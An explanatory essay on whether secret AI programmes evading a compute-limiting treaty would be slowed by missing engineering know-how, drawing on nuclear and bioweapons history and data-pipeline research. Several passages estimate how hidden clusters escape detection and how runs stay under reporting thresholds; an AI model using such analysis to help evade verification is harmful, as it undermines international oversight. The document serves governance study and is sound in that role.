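# Would small secret AI programmes fail for lack of engineering know-how?

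## The claim, and what a small cluster could do

One way to limit artificial intelligence (AI) by international agreement is to limit computing power. A large AI model is made in a training run, in which specialised chips adjust billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model predicts its training text well. The chips are expensive, few factories make them, and a building full of them uses enough electricity for outsiders to notice. An agreement can therefore cap the size of training runs and send inspectors to where the chips are. The obvious way to evade such an agreement is a clandestine programme, an AI development effort that uses undeclared chips and is hidden from inspectors, rival states or its own government.

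Besides chips, such a programme needs people who can prepare the data, choose many settings, keep the machines running for weeks and work out why a model is worse than it should be. Engineers learn much of this on the job, at the companies that already do it. The strong form of the claim is that a hidden group with enough chips but no experienced staff would fail. If that were true, inspectors would have an easier job. In weaker forms, the group gets its model, but the model comes later, costs more or is worse than what an experienced team would have got from the same chips.

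Which form is true matters a good deal to anyone drafting an agreement. Under the strong form, inspectors could leave small hidden clusters alone. Under the weaker ones, missing know-how buys time, and the amount of time is what counts. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a halt that could last decades; a delay of a year or two would do little for a halt of that length. (They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, MIRI, a non-profit that wants no one to build AI far smarter than humans until someone knows how to do it safely.)

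Whether the claim applies also depends on who runs the secret project. Scher and colleagues worry about countries that stay outside the agreement and about covert state-backed projects inside it. A state with leading AI companies on its soil could move experienced engineers into a secret project, so the claim applies only to states without such an industry and to private groups.

### Three answers

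One argument that skill is a real barrier is that few people have it. Scher and colleagues estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people worldwide can contribute to frontier AI research, and they build part of their verification scheme on that scarcity. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that independent researchers and smaller organisations often lack the computing, money and infrastructure to study training methods as well as company researchers can. This evidence is weaker than it looks because it mixes skill with money, and a group that already has the chips has covered much of the expense. Better support comes from the sociology of science, where researchers have watched competent laboratories fail to copy a device from its published description.

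The opposing view is that engineering skill spreads and chips are the scarce resource. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft agreement argues that software is much harder to police than nuclear weapons, so control should fall mainly on hardware. Scher and colleagues guess that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that if both countries paused, the next closest actor would probably need a couple of years. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, had already warned that adapting a released model was taking less expertise and computing power over time. The MIRI team thus appears on both sides, but the two positions are compatible because a skill that is rare now can be common in five years. However, the team's catch-up guesses concern organisations that hire, publish and buy in the open,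 and a hidden group can do little of that.

A third answer is that AI systems will soon supply the skill themselves, which would make the first two answers matter less. In *What Papers Don't Tell You*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a system of AI agents that writes working code from machine-learning papers and recovers part of what the papers leave out. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) reports that language models can learn from what experts do, put into words what the experts could not, and so help novices. However, *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) predicts that gaps in unwritten knowledge will hold AI systems back on frontier tasks. Writing the code for a published method is also a much smaller job than keeping a large training run going for two months.

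### What goes into a model

People in the field usually count four inputs: compute, data, algorithms and talent. Compute is the amount of arithmetic, measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, and the size of a training run is its total FLOP. Data is the text, code and other material the model learns from, and both its quality and its quantity matter. Algorithms are the designs and training techniques. Talent is the people, and it takes effect through the other three inputs. Good engineers get more arithmetic out of the same chips, more learning out of the same text, and new techniques out of failed experiments. A programme short of talent therefore wastes some of its other inputs.

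A team typically starts by gathering raw text, removing rubbish and duplicates, and deciding how much of each kind to keep. It trains small models to choose an architecture (the layout of the network) and settings such as how fast the weights should change. It then pretrains the model, teaching it to predict text. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training. The run occupies the whole cluster, and engineers watch it, restart it after faults and sometimes return it to an earlier point. In post-training, the team trains the model further on worked examples, human or automatic ratings and problems with checkable answers. This turns the text predictor into an assistant, a reasoner or an agent that carries out tasks. The team tests throughout and goes back a stage or two if a result is bad.

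A model's recipe is the full set of choices behind it, including the order of the stages. The definition in Scher and colleagues' draft covers architectures, optimisers (the rules for updating weights), ways of cutting text into units, data curation, data generation, ways of splitting work across chips, and training algorithms. Some of this is codified knowledge, set out in papers, code or logs that a stranger can follow, and the dispute is about the rest.

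A hidden group could skip pretraining, though, and go straight to post-training, because developers have released many open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download.

### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

The chemist Michael Polanyi introduced the idea that scientists have tacit knowledge, skill that they have not written down or cannot fully write down. The best-known test of this idea is *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974), in which the sociologist Harry Collins followed the spread of a new gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory had one running in 1968 and announced it early in 1970. In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and interviewed their staff. He later visited the North American laboratories that the British ones had learned from.

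Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even counting preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had taken on someone from one. Four of the twelve transfers he mapped involved people moving for a long period. Even visits often failed at first, because the builders of working lasers did not know which features mattered.

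Collins explained one such feature decades later, in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021). Someone working from the circuit diagram would naturally stand the large, heavy capacitor on the bench. The wire to the top electrode was then too long, so its inductance (its resistance to sudden changes of current) was too high and the laser did not work. Anyone who had seen a working laser had seen the awkward metal frame that held the capacitor up near the electrode.

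Overstating the precision required also did harm. One source laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very exactly. A British laboratory found this impossible. Another filed the electrodes roughly to shape using templates, and an American laboratory used lengths of aluminium banister rail; both lasers worked. Collins estimated the avoidable loss in this episode at perhaps six months and £2,000.

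The study gives only limited support to the strong form of the claim, because it covers about a dozen laboratories at an early moment. Collins did not rule out that somebody could build the laser without help, and he noted that one British and one French laboratory were no more than six months behind the Canadians with the more advanced design. Written accounts also improved. A later article gave scale drawings, tool-making instructions and part numbers, although an American team that used it began by phoning its authors. Some gaps last far longer. Western laboratories did not repeat a Russian measurement on sapphire crystals until 1999, about twenty years after the original, and Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, blamed missing tacit knowledge for at least part of the delay. Secret weapons programmes are a closer parallel to hidden AI work than either case.

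Machine learning is easier to copy from a published description than a laser in one way and harder in another. It is easier because a published training program contains every step the machine carries out, whereas a circuit diagram can omit details such as the length of a lead. The program usually doesn't include the reasons for the choices or a record of what went wrong before, though. It is harder because failure is less obvious. A working laser was unmistakable, since its beam could make a laboratory wall smoke. A training run nearly always produces a model of some sort, so a team that has never seen a good run may not realise that its own is bad.

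Some kinds of tacit knowledge are also harder to get than others. Li and colleagues take three kinds from Collins and define them by what a newcomer would need to make the right decision. R₀ is the paper alone. R₁ adds the papers it cites and their code, R₂ adds the results of the newcomer's own attempt, and R₃ adds the code and results of many other projects with similar working habits. A decision counts as tacit if R₃ settles it but R₀ does not.

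- Relational knowledge is unwritten but writable. Authors leave it out because they expect readers to know it, and R₁ is enough to recover it.
- Somatic (literally "bodily") knowledge comes only with practice. In machine learning it includes judging from a training log whether code is correct, and it takes R₂.
- Collective knowledge belongs to a group. It consists of conventions and tricks that no single member could list, and a newcomer needs R₃.

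These kinds of knowledge are not equally hard for a hidden group to acquire. Public code or one well-informed recruit can easily fill relational gaps. Practice takes months and chip time. Collective knowledge is the hardest to get, because newcomers ordinarily pick it up by joining the community, and secrecy gets in the way of that. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) places this knowledge in communities, as Collins does, but Li and colleagues treat it as something software can extract from a large enough collection of other people's projects. On 40 recent papers, their system came within about 10% of the official code's performance on average. Their definition makes this result look somewhat better than it is, because it doesn't count a decision as tacit knowledge if nothing in R₃ settles it. That would exclude whatever leading laboratories keep to themselves.

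### The draft agreement's limits

Scher and colleagues drafted a full example agreement, led by the United States and China, though they concede that the political will for it does not exist. Its limits are still a useful guide to what "small" might mean. The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. It also bans post-training above 10²³ FLOP, a rule aimed at models that existed before the agreement. Developers must report any run above 10²² FLOP beforehand and get approval from inspectors. Smaller runs are unrestricted.

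A separate limit applies to hardware. The yardstick is the H100, a widely used AI chip from the American company Nvidia, and an H100-equivalent is the computing power of one. Anyone holding a connected set of chips worth more than 16 H100-equivalents must keep it in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. (The draft also restricts research and keeps track of researchers.)

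An H100 peaks at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in the 16-bit number format common in training, but no run sustains that peak for long. At 40% utilisation, meaning that a run uses 40% of the peak, sixteen chips deliver 16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. At that rate, a run of 10²² FLOP takes about 1.6 million seconds, or 18 days, and a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes a hundred times as long, or about five years. Scher and colleagues get shorter times because they assume 50% utilisation and an 8-bit format in which the chip runs twice as fast, assumptions they describe as realistic but optimistic.

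| Size of run | Rule in the draft | 16 H100s, 16-bit, 40% | 16 H100s, 8-bit, 50% | 1,000 H100s, 16-bit, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | approval needed above this | 18 days | 7.3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²³ FLOP | post-training banned above this | 6 months | 10 weeks | 3 days |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | all training banned above this | 5 years | 2 years | 29 days |

The gap between five years and two comes from engineering alone. It takes care to train in 8-bit arithmetic without degrading the model, and to reach 50%. In the post-training row, a group that starts from a downloaded model could cross the line within months on hardware it may hold openly.

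A clandestine programme would be unlikely to stop at sixteen chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification methods, concludes that facilities which make no effort to hide stay mostly detectable down to roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, and that detection gets sharply worse below that. With active concealment, even sites of 10,000 to 100,000 might escape notice. Only a lack of know-how, if anything, would therefore stop a programme with a small cluster, meaning tens to a few thousand chips. As the last column of the table shows, a thousand chips reach the ban threshold in a month. In three months they could match the roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in 2025.

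### Counting the cost of inexperience

The times in the table assume that nothing breaks, that the first attempt is the one worth keeping, and that the team trains as cleverly as anyone else. A clumsy team loses on every count. One formula puts the losses together:

**usable compute = chips × peak speed × time × utilisation × share of time running × share of compute spent on the run that is kept × recipe efficiency**

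The first three terms depend on money and patience, and the other four depend on skill. Utilisation falls when chips wait for data or for each other. The share of time running falls when machines fail and nobody can restart them quickly. The next term covers trial runs, false starts and discarded models, some of which even the best teams cannot avoid. Recipe efficiency compares the team's methods with those of a leading laboratory. At 0.5, the team needs twice the arithmetic for an equally good model. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the arithmetic needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year, so a team two years behind on methods would have a recipe efficiency of about one ninth.

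Because the terms multiply, ordinary inefficiency in each one can produce a large total loss. A cluster of 1,000 H100s running at full speed for a year would do about 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Suppose an experienced team gets 40% utilisation, runs 90% of the time, spends half its compute on the run it keeps and has a first-rate recipe. Its usable compute is about 5.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. (These percentages are illustrative, not measured.) A novice team that does half as well on each of the four ends up with a sixteenth of that, about 3.5 × 10²³. To make up the difference, it could run for sixteen years or use 16,000 chips, but an unconcealed site with that many chips is in the range where it becomes detectable. Lack of skill can therefore protect an agreement indirectly, even if it never stops anyone outright.

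The formula leaves out the compute that somebody else used to train a downloaded model, so it understates what a group starting from one can reach. It treats its terms as independent, though pushing chips harder may also cause more faults. It also assumes that extra compute can always make up for missing skill, which is false wherever a result depends on a method the team never finds. No amount of compute is enough in that case. The laser builders with the capacitor on the bench got no beam at all, and ten copies of the same apparatus would have given them none either. The strong form of the claim holds only if making a model includes at least one step like that, and only until someone on the team finds the method or someone outside publishes it.

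## What secret weapons programmes show about missing know-how

The idea that a group can have everything it needs for a dangerous technology except the skill to use it comes largely from studies of nuclear weapons. The best-known version is in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), where Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi asked whether the world could "uninvent" the bomb and concluded that in a limited sense it could.

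They argued that nuclear physics textbooks will survive anything short of social collapse, but that much of the skill of designing and making a weapon exists only in people and fades without practice. If every state stopped this work for long enough (they suggested two generations), the last designers would die without having trained anyone. A later government could still get a bomb, but it would have to reinvent much of it, and there is no reason to expect that to be easier than it was the first time. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats this loss of skill as one part of a larger task, in which states also dismantle the institutions and supply networks behind the weapons.

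A halt to AI development lasting decades might have a similar effect, though it would be weaker under MIRI's draft agreement because anyone could still keep in practice by training small models. The argument also applies to groups that never had the skill, such as a hidden AI programme without experienced staff.

### The designers' own accounts

The physicists who started the American wartime project expected the bomb itself to be the easy part. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos, because he thought it would be obvious how to put a weapon together once the nuclear material was available. Robert Oppenheimer, who became the laboratory's director, wrote in May 1942 that three experienced men and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. By 1945 the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000. Mackenzie and Spinardi point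 out in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that many of them worked on engineering tasks the physicists had underestimated.

Nuclear weapons design still depended on experience four decades later. The study, reprinted as a chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), drew on interviews with nearly fifty current and former staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. The designers had computer programs of up to a million lines and always had access to the world's fastest machines. Even so, they regarded a prediction as pretty good if the measured force of an explosion came within 25% of it. They also relied on what they called judgement, a feel for which parts of a program to trust and which small changes would matter. A new designer needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained, and senior colleagues reviewed every design. One interviewee estimated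 that the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s. Another had tried to write the whole craft down in a classified textbook but failed because, he said, it was "too dynamic".

MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that some of this testimony was part of a campaign against a complete ban on nuclear testing, and that members of a threatened profession have reason to call their skill irreplaceable. The designers also worked on highly refined weapons, in which small errors could ruin the result, whereas cruder designs tolerate more error. A secret AI group that wanted a serviceable model rather than the best in the world would probably need less of this judgement too.

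### States that tried to copy

If written knowledge were enough, a state with a good description of a working bomb should have been able to build one quickly. The Soviet Union got such a description in June 1945, when Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, handed over a diagram and detailed account of the bomb the Americans were about to test. Other spies supplied more. *Notes on Dark Sun*, a reader's notes on a history of the hydrogen bomb, quotes a Soviet physicist who found about 10,000 pages of secret reports, mostly American, in the safes of the department that handled atomic espionage.

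Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, already had a team working on its own design but decided that copying the American one was safer. His team learned from Fuchs's papers which approach worked, so it could drop some of the alternatives that the Americans had pursued in parallel. The papers saved much less of the practical work, and by Khariton's account his people had to repeat all the same calculations and experiments. When he first asked for 70 staff, officials asked why he needed so many, but he eventually needed many times that number. Engineering caused the most trouble, and in 1948 the project brought in an experienced mechanical engineer as Khariton's deputy. The first Soviet test came in 1949, four years after the papers arrived, which was slightly longer than the Americans had needed to make the original.

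More than twenty members of Britain's atomic bomb team had worked at Los Alamos, and after an American law of 1946 ended the collaboration, they helped to write a manual from memory. They could list the bomb's components. But they had been spread across the divisions of Los Alamos, so none of them had seen everything, and they knew what a finished part should look like but not necessarily how to make it. In 1944, planners had expected a research establishment of fewer than 400 people to handle both reactors and weapons. By the start of 1952, the establishment had more than 5,000 non-industrial staff, over 1,000 of them working on weapons. Building the bomb took five years, and it differed from the American one, partly because the British team judged the American design unsafe to carry fully assembled in an aircraft.

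MacKenzie and Spinardi give approximate dates for the programmes that reached a test.

| State | Programme began | First test | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 |
| United Kingdom | 1947 | 1952 | 5 |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | about 9 |
| India | about 1964 | 1974 | about 10 |

No later programme was faster than the first, although the states running them all knew that a bomb was possible. Missing skill may be part of the reason, but we cannot tell from the dates how much it mattered, because these states were also building the industry that makes nuclear material. The Soviet Union was building it in a country wrecked by the war. Britain had less to spend on material than the United States, and other government bodies were slow to release skilled staff. The claim about AI is about a secret group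 that already has its chips, so the useful cases are those in which a group had the nuclear material and lacked only the skill.

The closest case is Livermore, the second weapons laboratory, which the United States opened in California in 1952 with money, nuclear material and full access to the written records of Los Alamos. Few of its staff had designed a weapon before. Its first two tests, in the spring of 1953, failed, the first so badly that the tower holding the device was still standing afterwards. Its first success came in March 1955, two and a half years after it opened. That is a fair estimate of how long inexperience can delay a well-supplied team. It is probably high for a team that only wants to copy, because Livermore had deliberately set out to do something different from Los Alamos, and the first tests of all five later states in the table seem to have succeeded.

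Pakistan may be another such case. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a 2013 article in the CIA's journal, Dennis cites press reports that China gave Pakistan blueprints and enough enriched uranium for two bombs in 1982. If the reports are right, the gift did little to speed up the programme, because Pakistani engineers still had to learn how to build a weapon. Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge rarely stops a determined state, but makes the early stages more likely to fail and the whole programme slower and more expensive.

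### The Nth Country Experiment

The best evidence on the other side comes from Livermore itself. In the spring of 1964, the laboratory asked young physicists with no weapons experience to design a nuclear weapon from published sources. The project was called the Nth Country Experiment, after analysts' term for whichever state would get the bomb next. According to the National Security Archive (2025), a Washington group that publishes declassified documents, David Dobson and David Pipkorn began the work, Robert Selden joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. Dobson and Selden finished their draft report in December 1966, after about three man-years of work, and the laboratory staged a hypothetical test of the design in April 1967.

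The organisers guarded against passing on tacit knowledge. The physicists could communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, so that no expert could give anything away through a facial expression. The physicists could use the laboratory's computers and unclassified technical help.

Officially, the team succeeded in producing a credible weapon design. Censors have removed most of the technical judgement from the released papers, but Dobson recalled that James Frank, the veteran designer who edited the report, told them the device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", comparable to Hiroshima. The Nuclear Museum cautions that the report also contains a critique by two reviewers, F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, who seem to have disagreed with parts of it, though the heavy cuts make their objections hard to judge.

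The job probably required less than three years. The team chose the harder of the two known types of bomb, partly because it was the more interesting problem, and the physicists said they could have finished the simpler type much sooner. But Frank suggested that not just any three physicists could have done the same. The laboratory selected its recruits strictly, and these three were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates.

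The experiment also stopped at a paper design. The blog post *Weekly Document 8 Reexamining the Nth Country Experiment* (2012) objects that producing a drawing is trivial compared with making the nuclear material and the parts and assembling them without dying. The team's report assumed that its imaginary country had factories and workshops, and one appendix estimated that a plutonium plant would cost about $60 million and need several hundred staff. The experiment therefore did not test the tacit knowledge involved in making the parts.

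Critics of the tacit-knowledge thesis can make a good case. Design knowledge did spread, both to several states and to three people working from published sources. The National Security Archive still regards access to nuclear material as the biggest barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons. MacKenzie and Spinardi partly agree with the critics. They accept that a newcomer learns from earlier programmes how hard the task is, that relevant skills also come from civil nuclear power and ordinary military engineering, and that somebody willing to take short cuts might build a crude device fairly quickly. They say South Africa did this to some extent.

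These points apply fairly directly to AI. A hidden team knows that large models work and roughly what they cost to train, and it can hire people who have run large computing systems for other purposes. If chips play the role of nuclear material, the history supports focusing inspections mostly on hardware. It is weaker evidence about a group that has already evaded inspectors.

### Aum Shinrikyo and the biological programmes

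Most hidden AI groups, other than those run by states, would resemble Aum Shinrikyo more than the Soviet Union. Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese cult that tried to make biological and chemical weapons in the early 1990s. It had tens of thousands of followers and access to hundreds of millions of dollars, according to CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal of the American military academy at West Point. The cult recruited scientists from among Japan's best graduates. Its biological programme failed, and its sarin nerve agent attack on the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995 killed 13 people, few for a crowded, enclosed place.

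*Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) examines the cult's difficulties with biological and chemical weapons. It draws on long interviews with leading members, some of them on death row, according to NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. When the Washington think tank CNAS published the first edition, Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, gave a simple reason why the cult did better with chemical weapons. He says in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas a properly trained chemist follows a recipe.

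That contrast is useful because it compares different tasks within the same organisation, with the same money and the same need to hide. Aum got further where written instructions and ordinary professional training covered most of the work. Even there, it achieved far less than its resources would suggest, so instructions and training were not enough on their own. Aum is also a single case, and an apocalyptic sect may fail for reasons unrelated to laboratory skill.

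Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) extends the point to governments. According to *Notes on Barriers to Bioweapons*, it mainly argues that tacit knowledge is the biggest obstacle to developing biological weapons. She found that secrecy and poor management spoiled much of the Soviet and Iraqi work. People learn a craft by watching and questioning one another, and they can't do that if security rules keep them apart or managers put them in the wrong teams. The Soviet programme had the resources of a superpower, so money and staff alone evidently did not solve the problem.

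Iraq's nuclear programme bought equipment abroad with some success, but its staff needed time to learn to run it. By the time it lost the Gulf War in 1991, Iraq had still not solved all the problems of making nuclear material or designing a weapon.

Secrecy does not always have this effect. The American wartime project was also secret, and it succeeded in three years. It put thousands of its people on one site in New Mexico, where they could talk to each other, and it could recruit many of the world's best physicists. A small secret programme might manage to bring its people together on one site, but it would have little hope of recruiting experts of that calibre.

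### How far the analogy carries

Weapons and AI models differ most in how easily they can be copied. Weapons staff told MacKenzie and Spinardi that no documentation had ever been exact enough to guarantee a replica. Two weapons built to the same design at different times could differ because a supplier had closed or a new worker had joined. A computer copies a training program or a set of weights without loss, and a downloaded model works immediately. Khariton's team got a description of a bomb, whereas a group with an open-weight model has the finished model and can make as many copies as it likes. But the group gets only what the developer chose to release, and weights alone do not reveal how to make a better model.

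Machine-learning experiments are also far cheaper and easier to repeat. Weapons designers could run few full tests because of the expense and the politics, and each explosion destroyed most of the instruments near it. A machine-learning team can train a small model in hours, record everything that happens and try again. Its mistakes waste electricity and time, whereas mistakes in a weapons programme can poison people. This advantage shrinks as training runs get larger. A team with 1,000 H100s needs a month for each run of 10²⁴ FLOP, so it gets at most a dozen attempts a year, too few to test the effect of each setting separately. It has to predict the large run from small ones, much as weapons designers predicted explosions from computer programs, and people who have seen many large runs will presumably do this better.

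Training a model requires almost no manual skill, which mattered so much in Aum's work with bacteria and in machining weapon parts. It still takes practice, but a hidden group with its own chips can practise as much as it likes without meeting anyone outside it.

Skill can also be built into equipment. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method of copying DNA. In the early years each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" to make it work, but later any laboratory could buy a machine. Software makes this easier, because a developer who adds a hard-won trick to a free training library makes it available to everyone at once.

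Two features of the weapons history do apply to AI. First, young weapons designers had senior colleagues to tell them which results looked wrong, and a secret AI team of newcomers would have nobody to do this. Second, knowledge is spread across an organisation. Britain still found gaps in its knowledge after more than twenty people had returned from Los Alamos. A leading AI company also divides its work among specialists in data, training and hardware, so one defector would bring only part of the know-how, possibly a valuable part, and would not know the things that neighbouring teams no longer wrote down.

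On balance, the comparison suggests that missing know-how is a weaker barrier in AI than it was with nuclear weapons, mainly because turning a design into a working product takes much less work in AI. Dobson and Selden finished with a report, and a state would have needed a reactor, workshops and a large workforce to turn it into a weapon. A group that has a correct training program and owns the chips has already done most of the construction, though it may still lack good training data.

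## Building the training data

Language models learn mostly from web pages. Few developers need to collect the pages themselves, because Common Crawl, a public archive, has been taking snapshots of the web since 2007. Most pages are poor training material, full of spam, menus, adverts or text copied from other pages, so the skill is in choosing the small part to keep.

*Olmo 3* (2025) describes the whole process, with counts. It is the technical report on a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that publishes its data and code as well as its models. The team started from 104 snapshots and trained on about one page in eighty.

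| Stage | Web pages left |
|---|---|
| Start | 252.6 billion |
| After rules on spam, length, repetition and language | 38.8 billion |
| After removing exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| After removing near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| After cutting repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| In the final training mix | 3.15 billion |

These pages supplied about three quarters of the 5.9 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) in the mix. Academic papers, code and mathematics supplied nearly all the rest.

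### Comparing two versions of the data

Reading samples of the data catches obvious faults, but *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) found that human judgements of quality were of limited use for picking pages that make a better model. Teams rely on ablations instead. They train small models that differ only in their data, give them the same tests, keep the dataset whose model scores higher, and assume that the ranking will hold at full size.

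Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues built a public dataset of 15 trillion tokens in this way (*The FineWeb Datasets*, 2024). Most of their test models had 1.7 billion parameters and trained on 28 billion tokens. They trained two models on each version of the data, with different random samples and starting weights, to reduce the effect of chance. They trained over 70 models and used about 80,000 H100-hours, which is seven months on 16 H100s or just over three days on 1,000.

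A training run needs roughly 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so a typical test used about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP and the longest about 4 × 10²¹. Both are below the draft agreement's reporting threshold of 10²² FLOP, so a group could learn this part of the work legally before starting anything it needed to hide.

DataComp-LM turned the ablation into a public contest. Entrants choose data from a pool of 240 trillion tokens, and the organisers fix everything else, including the training code. They can compete at five levels of compute, with models of 400 million to 7 billion parameters. The main score, Core, averages 22 tests and runs from 0 for guessing to 100 for a perfect result. The organisers' own 416 experiments are still among the best evidence on how much each step helps.

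### Cleaning the text

The first step is to extract the readable text from each page's code. Common Crawl supplies plain text, but it is full of menus and boilerplate. DataComp-LM found that models trained on freshly extracted text scored 24.1 or 24.5 on Core, depending on the extraction tool, while models trained on Common Crawl's text scored 20.7. A team that used Common Crawl's text would see no error message and would discover the problem only by running the comparison or opening the files.

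The team next applies rules that drop pages in the wrong language, very short pages and pages full of symbols. A classifier then scores the remaining pages, and the team keeps the best ones. In DataComp-LM, a very simple word-based classifier beat more elaborate ones, but the results depended on which examples of good text it learned from. A model of 7 billion parameters scored 35.7 on Core when the examples came from Wikipedia, an obvious choice, and 41.0 when they were answers to instructions and popular posts from a Reddit forum for simple explanations.

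A badly chosen filter can be worse than no filter. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports that a filter favouring pages that resemble the code site GitHub cut average accuracy on ten general benchmarks to 52.3%, from 56.0% with no filter. Few people would think to use the Reddit forum. The DataComp-LM team found it by trial and error, but once they had published it, anyone could copy it in an afternoon.

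The most instructive failure in the FineWeb work came from removing duplicates. Penedo and colleagues first removed near-copies across all 96 of their snapshots at once, starting with the newest. Models trained on the result were hardly better than models trained on data with the copies left in. The team then took a snapshot from 2013 and trained one model on the tenth of it that had survived and another on the discarded pages. The model trained on the discarded pages was better. Samples of the surviving text also contained more adverts and lists of keywords. This was probably because decent pages reappeared in later snapshots, so their older copies were removed, while junk disappeared from the web and so stayed in the dataset. The team switched to removing duplicates within each snapshot separately, which left 20 trillion tokens instead of 4 trillion.

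The Olmo 3 team later did remove copies across the whole collection, but then deliberately repeated the best pages. In the report's worked example, the pipeline drops the worst 40% of pages and includes the best 5% seven times. Both pipelines produce good models, but a newcomer who took the removal step from one and everything else from the other might well recreate the 2013 problem.

### Mixing, rewriting and the final stage

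The team must also decide how much of each source to use. For Olmo 3, it trained swarms of tiny models, each with 30 million parameters and a different mix, and fitted a formula that predicted test results from the proportions. The rule of thumb was five models per source or topic. For 24 topics that means 120 models and about 6.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or some three hours on sixteen H100s at 40% utilisation. (Models this small use chips less efficiently, so a real swarm would take longer.)

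A small source can supply only a limited share of the training data before its text runs out and has to be repeated. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that making up to four passes over the same text is almost as good as training on new text, but that further passes soon stop helping. The Olmo 3 team allowed between four and seven passes.

The benefit of clever mixing is uncertain. In *Advancement or Acceleration?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that an equal split between seven sources did about as well as the best of five published mixing methods, on a test that also weighted the sources equally. They argue that selecting data raises the level a model can eventually reach only if the original training data differs from the target, meaning what the model is for, and that otherwise it just gets the model there sooner. They also propose a check that requires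 training only one model. A team trains it on the unselected data and compares its errors on that data with its errors on the target, after correcting for how hard each text is. If the difference is small, elaborate selection will probably bring no lasting gain.

Standard advice can also go out of date. Adding Wikipedia, books and similar sources to an older web dataset raised its Core score from 23.7 to 25.9, but adding them to DataComp-LM's well-filtered data lowered the score from 31.1 to 29.9.

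Many teams now add synthetic text, which a language model has written or rephrased. *Nemotron-CC* (2024) describes a public dataset of 6.3 trillion tokens, of which 1.9 trillion are rephrased web pages. In later tests by the benchmark-matching researchers, a model trained only on the rephrased part averaged 60.6% on the ten benchmarks, against 55.6% for one trained only on the original pages. The gap overstates the value of rephrasing, because the dataset's makers rephrased the best pages five times and the worst only once. The Olmo 3 team tested each style of the rephrased text separately and kept only the question-and-answer pairs, because every other style did worse than ordinary web text.

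Licences also prevented the same team from using two successful synthetic datasets, so it tried to recreate them by following the published methods with a different model doing the rewriting. This was a small test of whether a team can reproduce another's work from written instructions. The recreated mathematics data raised scores on a standard set of competition problems by 18.5 points, compared with 16.0 for the original. The recreated programming data raised scores on a coding test by 5.0 points, compared with 10.3 for the original, and caught up only when the team used more of it. A clandestine programme could ignore the licences and use the original datasets.

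Pretraining ends with a shorter stage, often called midtraining, on selected material. For Olmo 3, this stage used 100 billion tokens, rich in mathematics, code, questions with answers, and worked reasoning. To test a candidate source, the team continued training an existing model on 5 billion tokens from that source mixed with 5 billion tokens of web text, then compared the result with training on 10 billion tokens of web text alone. For mathematics, the team tried 25 sources in 80 tests and kept five. It also ran five rounds of full trial runs with sources combined, because sources that help individually may not help together.

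If all 80 tests used the 7-billion-parameter model, they took about 3.4 × 10²² FLOP, which would take two months on sixteen H100s or a day on 1,000. Even a small cluster could therefore run them. Inventing 25 plausible candidates probably takes more skill than testing them.

### When small tests mislead

The ablation depends on rankings that hold as models grow, and they mostly do. Across ten ways of preparing data, *DataComp-LM* reports a correlation of 0.84 between results at 400 million parameters and results at 7 billion. The correlation rises to 0.98 when the test models have 3 billion parameters. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) reports that only very small test models, around 370 times smaller than the target, tended to predict poorly.

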